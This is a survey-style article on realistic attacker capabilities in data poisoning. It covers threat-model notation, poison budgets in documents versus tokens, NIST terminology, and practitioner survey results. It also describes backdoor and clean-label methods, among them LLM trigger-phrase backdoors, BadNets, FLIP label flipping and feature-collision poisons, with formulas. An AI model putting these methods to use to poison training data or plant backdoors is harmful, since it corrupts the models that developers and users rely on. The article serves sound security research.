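# Realistic attacker capabilities in data poisoning

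## What a poisoning threat model has to specify

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker tampers with some of that data without touching the finished model. The developer then trains on it as usual, and the resulting model behaves differently from what the developer intended. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Poisoning matters more now because developers of large models collect much of their data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

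How worrying an attack is depends heavily on what its inventor assumed about the attacker. An attacker who can rewrite a tenth of a dataset is a different problem from one who can leave comments under news articles. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that researchers disagree about what "poisoning" means. Some use the word only for tampering with the data, while others include tampering with the training procedure, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. In data poisoning proper, the developer keeps control of the training and only the data is bad.

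### Training data, labels and backdoors

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs the function on one batch of examples after another and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. In supervised learning, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For example, a photograph of a road sign might have the label "stop".

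In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Nobody has to label this text, because it already contains the next token. Post-training comes afterwards and uses much less data, which the developer chooses more carefully, such as ideal answers to instructions or human judgements about which of two answers is better. For Olmo 3, an open family of language models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, a ratio of about 130 to one. A fixed amount of poison is therefore a much larger share of the post-training data, though it is less clear how an outsider would get it in there.

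NIST describes a 2008 poisoning attack on a spam filter in which the attacker sends junk mail stuffed with words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as spam, learns to associate the ordinary words with spam, and starts blocking real mail. The damage is general, and the owner will probably notice it.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the behaviour it plants in the model appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST treats as the first backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained classifier handles ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the patch to the target class. The same idea works on text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025),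 Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models that write normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, then produce gibberish. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

### The attack in symbols

Let D be the clean training data, with N examples. The attacker's powers define a set T(D), which contains every dataset they could turn D into. They pick one of these, D′, and the developer trains on it. If M stands for the training procedure and J for whatever the attacker is trying to increase, the attacker's problem is:

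maximise J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

This formulation comes from Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, with the notation slightly simplified. For the spam filter, J would be the number of legitimate messages the filter blocks. For a backdoor, J would be the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, and the attacker would also want performance on clean inputs to stay the same.

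Whether an attack is realistic depends almost entirely on T(D), which must first specify the operations the attacker can perform.

- **Injection** adds new examples and leaves the old ones alone: D′ = D ∪ P, where P holds k poisoned examples. The dataset grows to N + k.
- **Modification** alters examples that are already there. In its most generous form the attacker takes out a set S of up to k examples and puts in the same number of arbitrary ones, S′, so that D′ = (D \ S) ∪ S′. The dataset stays at N.
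- **Removal** only deletes: D′ = D \ S.

When the budget is small, replacing k examples and injecting k examples produce training sets of practically the same size (N and N + k), but replacement gives the attacker more power. An attacker who injects has to outweigh all the clean data, while one who replaces can also remove clean examples that would have contradicted the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that injection can never poison the whole training set, while some work on modification perturbs every example. They consider injection more realistic, because changing existing data normally requires breaking into the developer's database.

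That argument holds for data the developer already stores, but not for datasets distributed as a list of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads separately. As NIST notes, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and serve different content from them, changing examples the dataset already lists without breaking into any system.

Few people have studied removal. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the literature on language models deals with insertion or substitution. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a paper on defences, includes removal in its definition of an attack's size, which is the number of examples that are in the clean set or the poisoned set but not in both. An insertion or a removal counts as one, and a modification counts as two because it removes the old example and adds a new one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small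 images, the paper's defence guarantees the classification of at least half the test images against nine insertions or removals, but against only four modifications.

### Rates, counts and units

A poisoning budget can be a count k, the number of poisoned examples, or a rate ε, their share of the data. The two are related by k = εN, where N is the total number of examples, but converting between them can go wrong in two ways.

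The smaller difference is in the denominator of the poisoning rate. Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, while Fendley and colleagues divide by the size of the whole training set, including the poison. The difference is negligible at low rates, since 1% by the first method is 0.99% by the second, but an attacker who doubles the dataset has a rate of 100% by the first method and 50% by the second.

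The unit causes more trouble. Suppose 250 poisoned documents get into a dataset of one million web documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 99.95 billion tokens in 236 million documents for the mix used in an intermediate training stage, or about 424 tokens per document. At that average length, one million documents hold about 424 million tokens.

The poisoning rate by document is 250 in a million, or 0.025%. The rate by token depends on how much poisoned text each document contains. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the total, which is four times the rate by document. An attacker who can only leave comments would add less text to each page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments averaging 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens.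 If 250 of the million pages each contain one such comment, the poison amounts to 12,500 tokens, or 0.003% of the total.

| 250 poisoned documents among one million | Rate by document | Rate by token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents of 1,680 tokens | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| One 50-token comment per page | 0.025% | 0.003% |

Working back from a percentage to the attacker's workload is even less certain. "The attacker controls 0.1% of the training data" could mean 1,000 documents of any length, or it could mean 424,000 tokens, which is about 250 long documents or about 8,500 comments. A paper that gives only the percentage leaves the workload uncertain by a factor of more than thirty.

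The poisoned share of examples can also differ from the poisoned share of tokens in small datasets. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on post-training data, the standard budget is ten poisoned instruction-and-response pairs, about 1% of the examples. In a representative configuration, those ten pairs contain roughly 3,000 of the 171,000 tokens, or 1.8%.

The poisoning rate also depends on the size of the dataset. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, though the attacker's work was the same in both cases. Whether a model's susceptibility depends on the rate or the count is an empirical question.

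In these formulas, k is the number of poisoned examples in the final training data. An outside attacker controls only how many examples they try to insert, and crawlers and filters determine how many of those get in.

### Control over content, labels and timing

Two attackers who can poison the same number of samples can differ in how much of each sample they control. Souly and colleagues let their attacker write whole documents, while an attacker who can only post comments gets a few dozen words on a page that somebody else wrote. Image researchers often cap the change to each pixel so that a poisoned picture still looks normal.

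A threat model also needs to specify whether the attacker supplies the labels along with the examples or another party assigns them. In NIST's malware detection example, an attacker can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures determine whether the file is labeled "malicious". Clean-label attacks work with correct-looking labels, while dirty-label attacks need wrong ones. This distinction mostly doesn't apply to pretraining, because the next token serves as the label, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels.

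Timing and placement are easy to forget because most studies fix them silently or in a single sentence, but they can matter a lot. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which training examples reached the model, and this was enough to slow or stop learning and even to plant backdoors. An attacker needs access to the training process to control the order, and the *PoisonForge* threat model explicitly excludes such control. Sosnin and colleagues assume that each poisoned example takes the exact position of the one it replaces. In their main pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered the poison at random, which seems closer to the situation of an attacker who can't control placement. An attacker on the open web needs the poisoned page to be online when the crawler or downloader arrives.

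A threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. In the standard computer security terms, which NIST uses, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. NIST describes white-box assumptions as very strong and justifies them mainly as a way to test defences against the worst case, but they are common. Fendley and colleagues remark that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. How much this knowledge helps depends on the attack. Lu and colleagues, who wanted to lower the overall accuracy of image classifiers, report that existing attacks using the training data alone are weak and often fail against deep networks.

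An attacker with no ties to the developer may still know something about how training data is filtered. The attacker in Graf and colleagues does not know which pages a crawler will visit and cannot see the developer's data or code, but can download publicly released filtering tools and run their own text through them. Open pipelines thus give outsiders some knowledge that older threat models attributed only to insiders.

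### NIST's names for these capabilities

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. It lists attacker capabilities for predictive AI, such as classifiers, and has a shorter list for generative AI.

| NIST's term | Meaning | List |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data | Both |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot set the labels of training examples | Predictive |
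| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Both |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning algorithm's code or a library it depends on | Predictive |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Predictive |
| Query access | The attacker submits queries and sees the outputs | Both |
| Resource control | The attacker alters documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | Generative |

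Data poisoning requires training data control. A backdoor also requires testing data control, because someone has to put the trigger into the input. Label limit is an odd entry in a list of capabilities because it restricts the attacker. NIST calls the clean-label setting, in which the attacker does not control the labels of poisoned examples, realistic for supervised learning, and says that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. The list for generative AI has no label limit, perhaps because pretraining text has no separate labels to restrict.

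These terms are more useful for sorting attacks into types than for judging whether anyone could carry one out. "Training data control" covers both a single forum post and write access to the entire corpus. Its definition includes inserting and modifying data but not removing it, and does not specify how much data the attacker can change or when.

### Outsiders and insiders

A threat model also has to specify the attacker's channel, because an outsider and an insider may both have "training data control" in NIST's sense. An outsider can act only through channels open to the public, such as websites, editable pages, comment forms and dataset repositories that accept uploads. An insider can reach the developer's own data or training systems. Lu and colleagues divide the outsider's options into sending bad data directly to a system that collects it, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, and leaving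 it on the web for a crawler to collect.

Waiting for a crawler sometimes works. Nepenthes is a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, captured 53 pages from one such maze during 2025, and that one of them is in FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus. One page is a tiny dose, but nobody needed access to FineWeb to get it there.

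At the other extreme, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) includes the case of a customer who hands the whole training job to an untrusted company. That company controls the data, the labels, the order of the training examples and the code, and the customer may never learn what the model was actually trained on. An attack with this much control goes beyond data poisoning into model poisoning.

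The harder cases fall between insiders and outsiders. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and add that how feasible this is has been less well studied. Contractors aren't employees, but they count as insiders here because their work goes directly into the developer's data. An employee who edits a public wiki in the hope that a crawler will pick up the edit is still using an outsider's channel.

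## What earlier studies assumed and what practitioners report

Four well-known papers published between 1988 and 2017 make very different assumptions about how much data the attacker has, who sets the labels and how the poison gets into the training data. They don't show researchers moving from insiders to outsiders over time, and the attacker with the most ordinary powers appears as early as 2008.

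### Malicious errors in learning theory

The oldest of the four, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, is a mathematical study that doesn't address any particular attack. Kearns and Li, who first presented it in 1988, asked how many bad examples a learning algorithm can tolerate. They used Leslie Valiant's model of learning, in which an algorithm sees random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is below a chosen level, α.

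Kearns and Li let an adversary spoil some of the examples. Each time the algorithm asks for an example, it gets a genuine one with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it gets whatever the adversary likes, including an example with the wrong label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the algorithm's internal state. Under very weak conditions on the kind of rule to be learned, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α for every distribution of the data unless

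ε < α / (1 + α)

(Kearns and Li use different letters; ε is still the poisoning rate here.) A learner can guarantee 90% accuracy (α = 0.1) only if the adversary controls less than one example in eleven, or about 9.1%. For 99% accuracy, the limit is just under 1%. More data or computing power can't raise these limits, because the bound applies to every algorithm.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose two rules for recognising spam agree on nearly everything but disagree about two kinds of message, u and w. Rule A treats u as legitimate and w as spam, and rule B does the opposite. Suppose rule A is correct and u makes up 10% of genuine legitimate mail. The adversary replaces one in eleven of the legitimate examples with a w. The genuine u messages are now 10% of the remaining ten-elevenths, which is also one in eleven, so u and w appear equally often among the examples labelled legitimate.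 The adversary does the same to the spam examples, with u and w swapped. If rule B were correct, the adversary could produce the same data by swapping the roles of u and w. The algorithm therefore has no way to tell which rule is correct, and choosing the wrong one misclassifies 10% of the legitimate mail.

The limit is also fairly close to what an algorithm can achieve. Kearns and Li show that, with enough examples, a rule that contradicts as few of them as possible will be good enough whenever ε is below α/4, although finding such a rule may take impractically long. Random errors do far less harm than malicious ones. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy even when almost half the labels are wrong at random, but an algorithm's error rate essentially can't fall below the rate of malicious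 errors.

Kearns and Li do not specify how an adversary would gain access to the training data. They had in mind errors from an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment or failing hardware, and they used an adversary to avoid making favorable assumptions about those errors. The adversary knows more than any real insider would, but it was not intended to represent one.

Their bound also concerns overall accuracy, so it is little reassurance about backdoors. It implies that an adversary who corrupts examples at a rate of ε can force an error rate of about ε/(1 − ε), which is negligible when ε is one in a million. A backdoor can work every time and still add almost nothing to overall error, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary inputs.

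### An attacker who can only send mail

NIST uses as an example the 2008 attack on a spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. In their scenario, an organisation uses SpamBayes to filter everyone's mail and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive.

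The attacker is an outsider who can only send email to the organisation. They can write anything in the body but have little control over the headers, and the organisation always trains on their messages as spam. The messages really are spam, so the labels are correct, and later researchers would call this a clean-label attack.

The attack exploits the way SpamBayes scores words. For a word w, the raw spam score is

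P(w) = H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w))

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers that contain w. Take 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word that occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, so it is good evidence that a message is legitimate. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.68. (SpamBayes then smooths these scores and combines those of the most significant words in each message.) A very common word barely moves. One that occurs in 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,000 spam messages goes from 0.44 to 0.45.

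The attacker doesn't know which less common words the victim's correspondents use, and so includes as many as possible. One version of the attack used an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it covered slang and common misspellings.

With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) made the filter so inaccurate that Nelson and colleagues judged most users would gain nothing by keeping it. They point out that the 1% is a little misleading, because the attack messages were very long. At 204 messages (2%), the two versions of the attack contained 6.4 and 7 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which implies that an attacker with 1% of the messages would have supplied roughly three-quarters of the tokens. Messages of that size are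 conspicuous, and Nelson and colleagues did not consider a user who looks through the training data and deletes them. They did find that a simple defence, which leaves out any message that badly harms the filter's accuracy, greatly reduced the effect.

The second attack by Nelson and colleagues needs fewer words but more knowledge. The attacker wants to block a particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and fills the spam with words that message is likely to contain. They tested this on 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in the target was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

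### From one poisoned example to outsourced training

In 2012 Battista Biggio and co-authors attacked support vector machines, classifiers in which a small number of training examples determine the boundary between two classes. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* that a single poisoned example was enough to reduce accuracy considerably, and that error on handwritten digits rose to as much as 15–20%.

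This attacker controls very little of the dataset, but Lu and colleagues class the attack among those that require knowledge of the training data, the target model and the training procedure. The attacker uses this knowledge to calculate how small changes to the poisoned example would affect the error on held-out examples, makes the most harmful change, and repeats. The attacker also chooses the example's label. Cinà and colleagues credit Biggio's paper with helping to introduce a method that requires less knowledge, in which the attacker collects similar data, uses it to design the poison, and relies on the attack also working on the real target. An outsider could do this if the developer accepts both examples and their labels from strangers.

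BadNets, published by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in 2017, is the only one of the four papers in which the attacker is clearly an insider, because a customer hands the whole training job to an outside company. That company has all of the data and can poison as much as it likes. Its main constraint is that the customer can test the finished model on separate data and reject it if the accuracy is poor. A backdoored model can pass that test, but as Cinà and colleagues note, an attack that lowered overall accuracy would fail it, so the setting only suits attackers with other goals. Other researchers later extended backdoors to cases where the victim does the training and the attacker can only tamper with the data.

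| Study | Attacker's share of the data | Who sets the labels | How the poison gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Any rate ε, to find the tolerable limit | The adversary | Unspecified |
| Nelson and colleagues | About 1% of messages | The victim, always as spam | The attacker sends email |
| Biggio, 2012 | As little as one example | The attacker | Injection |
| BadNets, 2017 | All of it | The attacker | The attacker runs the training |

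The claim that early work assumed insiders is true of attacks that change examples the developer already stores, since that normally takes a break-in, but it is not true in general. Some of the attacks that require the most control over stored data are fairly recent. Cinà and colleagues single out two attacks on deep networks, by Feng and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues, in which the attacker makes small changes to almost the entire training set. They remark that it is hardly surprising that poisoning works under those conditions. Lu and colleagues suggest a setting where this assumption makes more sense. People who want to stop others from training on their photographs, for example, control all of those photographs, and the "attack" protects them.

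The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues list look more like the spam attack than like BadNets. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations with users, and it learned from them to make offensive statements. Extremists submitted pictures with false labels to make Google's image search return antisemitic results. Neither the users nor the extremists needed access to the companies' systems.

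### How much data researchers give the attacker

Many studies have assumed that attackers can poison a large share of the training data. A survey by Cinà and colleagues sorted about 45 attacks on image classifiers into three categories by the share of training data the attacker poisons: up to 10%, up to 30%, and more than 30%. Kathrin Grosse, who co-wrote the survey, later used it as a benchmark for industry practice. The counts below come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which uses "poisoning" for attacks that lower a model's accuracy and counts backdoors separately.

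| Share of training data altered | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0 | 12 |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 32 |

All 16 poisoning papers in the survey, and nearly two-thirds of the backdoor papers, assumed the attacker controlled at least a tenth of the data, which would be 100,000 documents in a corpus of one million. Grosse and colleagues also cite one poisoning paper outside the survey that stayed below 10%, and mention a few other exceptions with less than 3%.

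These counts are rough because the categories are wide and the key to the original table doesn't specify whether a paper's figure is the smallest amount that worked or the largest amount tried. An attack that also succeeds with 2% of the data could be in the middle row. The papers are also about images, so we can learn little from them about what researchers assume for language models.

Cinà and colleagues also object to how much some studies assume the attacker knows. In some attacks on individual images, the researchers design the poison around one test image and then measure success on that same image. That is fine if the attacker can submit an identical file later. It is much less convincing for a camera on a car, because a new photograph of the same stop sign will differ in angle and lighting, which the attacker doesn't control.

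Cinà and colleagues defend generous assumptions about the attacker as a way to test systems against the worst case, which is also how NIST defends white-box assumptions. The reasoning follows from treating the attack as a maximisation over T(D), the set of datasets the attacker can produce. If the weak attacker's set lies inside the strong attacker's set, the weak attacker's best attack can't do more damage than the strong attacker's best attack. A defence proven to withstand any replacement of 10% of the examples therefore also withstands the replacement of 0.1%. Kearns and Li's result for rates below α/4 is a guarantee of this type.

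This argument justifies using strong attackers to test defences, but it doesn't justify treating their successes as evidence of danger. An attack that works with control of 20% of the data may fail completely with 0.1%. A failed attack with 20% doesn't establish safety either, because there may be a better attack that nobody has tried. It is also often unclear which of two attackers is stronger. An attacker who can make only invisible changes to 30% of the images controls more of the data than one who can add 1% of anything they like, but neither can do everything the other can.

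Preparing for the worst case can also reduce a model's accuracy. Cinà and colleagues cite work in which more heavily regularised models, which fit their training data less closely, resisted poisoning better but were slightly less accurate on clean data. A company that faces only weak attackers might reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

### What 271 practitioners reported

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited participants through social media, Slack communities and personal contacts, and didn't pay them. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and asked each person to answer for a single project. Only 201 people answered everything, but Grosse and colleagues kept the 70 partial responses, so the percentages for the whole sample include people who skipped a given question.

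Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor attack requires. On these figures, outsiders usually cannot directly access an ordinary company's training data.

The share of companies that let strangers alter their training data could be lower than 6.6%, because participants may have taken "accessible" to mean only that others can read the data. They had to choose between "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all". A company that trains on a dataset anyone can download might well choose the first answer, even though no outsider can change the company's copy.

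Data that nobody outside can access may still come from public places. Among participants with inaccessible training data, 47.1% used no public data at all. About 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and about 17% took more than half. (These percentages fit a group of 121 people. Since 71.6% of the sample is 194 people, they probably describe only those who answered "not accessible at all", and the 71.6% probably includes those with access control.)

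For the whole sample, Grosse and colleagues compared the public share of the data with the shares that attackers alter in the literature:

| Share of training data from public sources | Participants |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | At most 10.7% |
| Over 30% | At most 30.3% |
| No reply | 20.7% |

The 10–30% range, which most of the papers studied, was the least common in practice. Companies tended to use a lot of public data or very little. The two middle-to-high figures are upper estimates because the answer options didn't match the categories. The options also jumped from "10–15%" to "25–50%", so a respondent with 20% public data had no correct answer.

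Grosse and colleagues also found that companies with more mature AI projects took less of their training data from public sources, as did practitioners with more AI experience, but both correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.23). They found no relationship between knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, and how open a company's data or models were.

These results can't be assumed to hold for developers of large language models. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, which are closer to spreadsheet data than to text scraped from the web. The recruiters also excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Three-quarters of the companies were headquartered in North America or Europe, and all the answers were self-reported.

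Newer survey evidence seems thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no detectable difference. Twelve people are too few to establish even this, and the study covers attitudes and education rather than who can access training data. The earlier survey, from 2023, is still more useful, although it is more than three years old.

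### Public sources and borrowed models

Grosse and colleagues compare public data with poisoned data as if the two were interchangeable. For example, they estimate that an attack that needs 5% of the training data would affect 40.6% of cases in their sample. That would be true only if an attacker could alter enough of the public data to make up 5% of all the training data, which is a very large assumption.

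Suppose a company trains on a million documents and takes half of them from the web, so its public share is 50%. An attacker whose website supplies 500 of them controls 0.05% of the documents, a thousandth of the public share. To reach the 10% common in the literature, the attacker would need 100,000 pages, most of which belong to newspapers, shops, government agencies and others with no reason to help. Not every poisoned page would reach the final training data, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what checks practitioners apply to public data.

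An outsider working through public sources can alter at most the public share of a training set, and most attackers could probably alter far less. If so, the gap between the literature and practice is wider than the survey's comparison suggests. Even a company whose data is 60% public doesn't normally face an attacker who controls 20% of its training set.

However, participants could only report the channels they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that actual exposure may be higher than reported. Few people would think to mention that a dataset still lists an expired domain that a stranger could buy. The access question was also limited to third parties, so the answers don't cover what a disgruntled employee could do.

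Reused models are another, perhaps larger, source of exposure. Of the 271 participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. A practitioner who fine-tunes a borrowed model depends on the original developer's data as well as their own, and may have no way to inspect it. Securing the company's own data doesn't remove poison already in the model, and fine-tuning on clean data may not either. Cinà and colleagues describe LatentBackdoor, an attack whose trigger is designed to survive when the victim retrains the model's last layers on clean data.

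Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 studied a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model. This case changes which attackers matter, because an outsider who cannot reach a particular company's training data might still affect that company, and many others, by poisoning the data used to train a widely used model.

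## Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

An outsider who leaves poisoned examples where a developer will collect them often cannot control how the developer labels them. This seriously limits attacks on models that learn from labelled examples. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a particular photograph of an otter for a dog. If they can add that photograph to the training data with the label "dog", they will probably succeed, because large networks can memorise odd examples. If someone honest labels it "otter" instead, adding the photograph makes the classifier more likely to get it right.

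Putting in the otter as a "dog" is a dirty-label attack, since a human checker would reject the label. Sosnin and colleagues describe clean-label attacks and label flipping with one pair of limits. The attacker may alter up to n examples, changing each input x by at most ε and each label y by at most ν:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ν

A clean-label attack requires both ν = 0 and a small ε. Setting ν = 0 leaves the labels unchanged, but if ε is large, the attacker can alter a picture of a frog until nobody would call it a frog, which makes its label wrong. Setting ε = 0 gives label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the labels.

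### Attacks that change only the labels

Label flipping leaves no strange-looking images or messages for anyone to notice, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists as its main advantage. The early studies used it to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) give the attacker a budget of L flips and ask which L labels would do the most damage. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 flips from just 100 examples. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly, so Xiao and colleagues use approximations. One treats the labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them in the direction that increases the error, and rounds them back.

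The attacker in this model knows the learning algorithm and all of the training data, and every label flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit. Counting flips equally seems generous to the attacker, since a wrong label on an obvious example should be easier to spot than one on a borderline case.

Planting a backdoor by changing labels alone looks impossible at first, because the trigger never appears in the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, found a way to do it, which they call FLIP. The attacker first trains a private model on conventionally backdoored data, with the trigger on the images and wrong labels, and saves its parameters at many points during training. They then look for labels that would push a model trained on the clean images along nearly the same path. Starting from saved parameters θₖ, one training step on the backdoored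 batch leads to θₖ₊₁, and one step on the clean images with adjusted labels leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

This produces fractional labels, such as 70% deer and 30% truck. Finally, the attacker completely flips the labels of the images whose adjusted labels lean most strongly towards a wrong class.

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Flipping 1,000 labels (2% of the examples) gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.8%. In the main version, the attacker knows the training images and the model's architecture, though Jha and colleagues report that the attack also works with incomplete knowledge. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that the flipped examples don't have to come from one class or share one wrong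 label, so a defence that relies on either pattern may miss them.

Jha and colleagues envision the attackers as paid crowd workers. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for example, labeled ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures. One difficulty is that the attackers have to mislabel the particular images that the calculation selected. Workers who see a tenth of the dataset would have to choose which images to mislabel from that tenth, and if several people label each image, they would also have to outvote the honest workers.

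The same method works when the labels come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, which may come from a stranger. A variant of FLIP that keeps the fractional labels passes the backdoor to the student, even though distillation on clean images had seemed to defend against backdoors. In one test of that defence, the trigger worked on a conventionally backdoored teacher 99.8% of the time and on its student only 0.2%.

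### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted to cause a chosen misclassification without any wrong labels. Their attacker picks a target image t, such as a photograph of an airplane, that the model should mistake for a frog. They also take an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base image b, and alter it to make the poison p:

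p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes for an image x just before its final classification step. The first term is small when the poison's list is close to the airplane's. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the frog's, and β sets the weight of this term.

The poison looks like a frog to a person, who labels it "frog", but the network places it next to the airplane. Training has to shift the boundary between the two classes until the poison lies on the frog side. The airplane lies at almost the same point, so it tends to end up there too. The attacker never alters the photograph of the airplane, which is useful if they won't control the finished model's inputs.

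This works best when a developer takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer, as people often do when they have little data. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a standard image network, on 900 dogs, 900 fish and a single poison (0.06% of the examples). They repeated this with 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2%, from 99.5%. They warn that a 100% success rate isn't normal for this kind of retraining. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801), so it was bound to fit the poison as well.

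A single poison fails when the developer retrains every layer, because the earlier layers change until the poison's features match those of other frogs again, and the target is still classified as an airplane. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisons (0.1% of the examples) made the model mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time. The success rate for making it mistake an airplane for a frog was 53% with random targets, and 70% when the attacker picked airplanes that the network already classified with low confidence. These networks started from pretrained parameters rather than being trained from scratch.

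The attacker needs to know the network and its parameters but not the training data. An attacker could plausibly know these if the developer downloads a well-known public network and retrains the last layer, but this is much less plausible if the developer trains a private model.

### Backdoors with correct labels

A backdoor attack that uses wrong labels needs very little poisoned data. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images (0.15%) were enough. But the mislabelled images are also easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits, so anyone who looked through those 300 would have seen that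 something was wrong.

Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class keeps every label correct, but the attack then hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class (1,250 images), only one of the ten classes passed a 50% success rate. A model can recognise a bird by its shape and colours, so learning the patch doesn't help it.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a separate classifier, with parameters θ and loss L, and looks for the small change to an image that confuses this classifier most:

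x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

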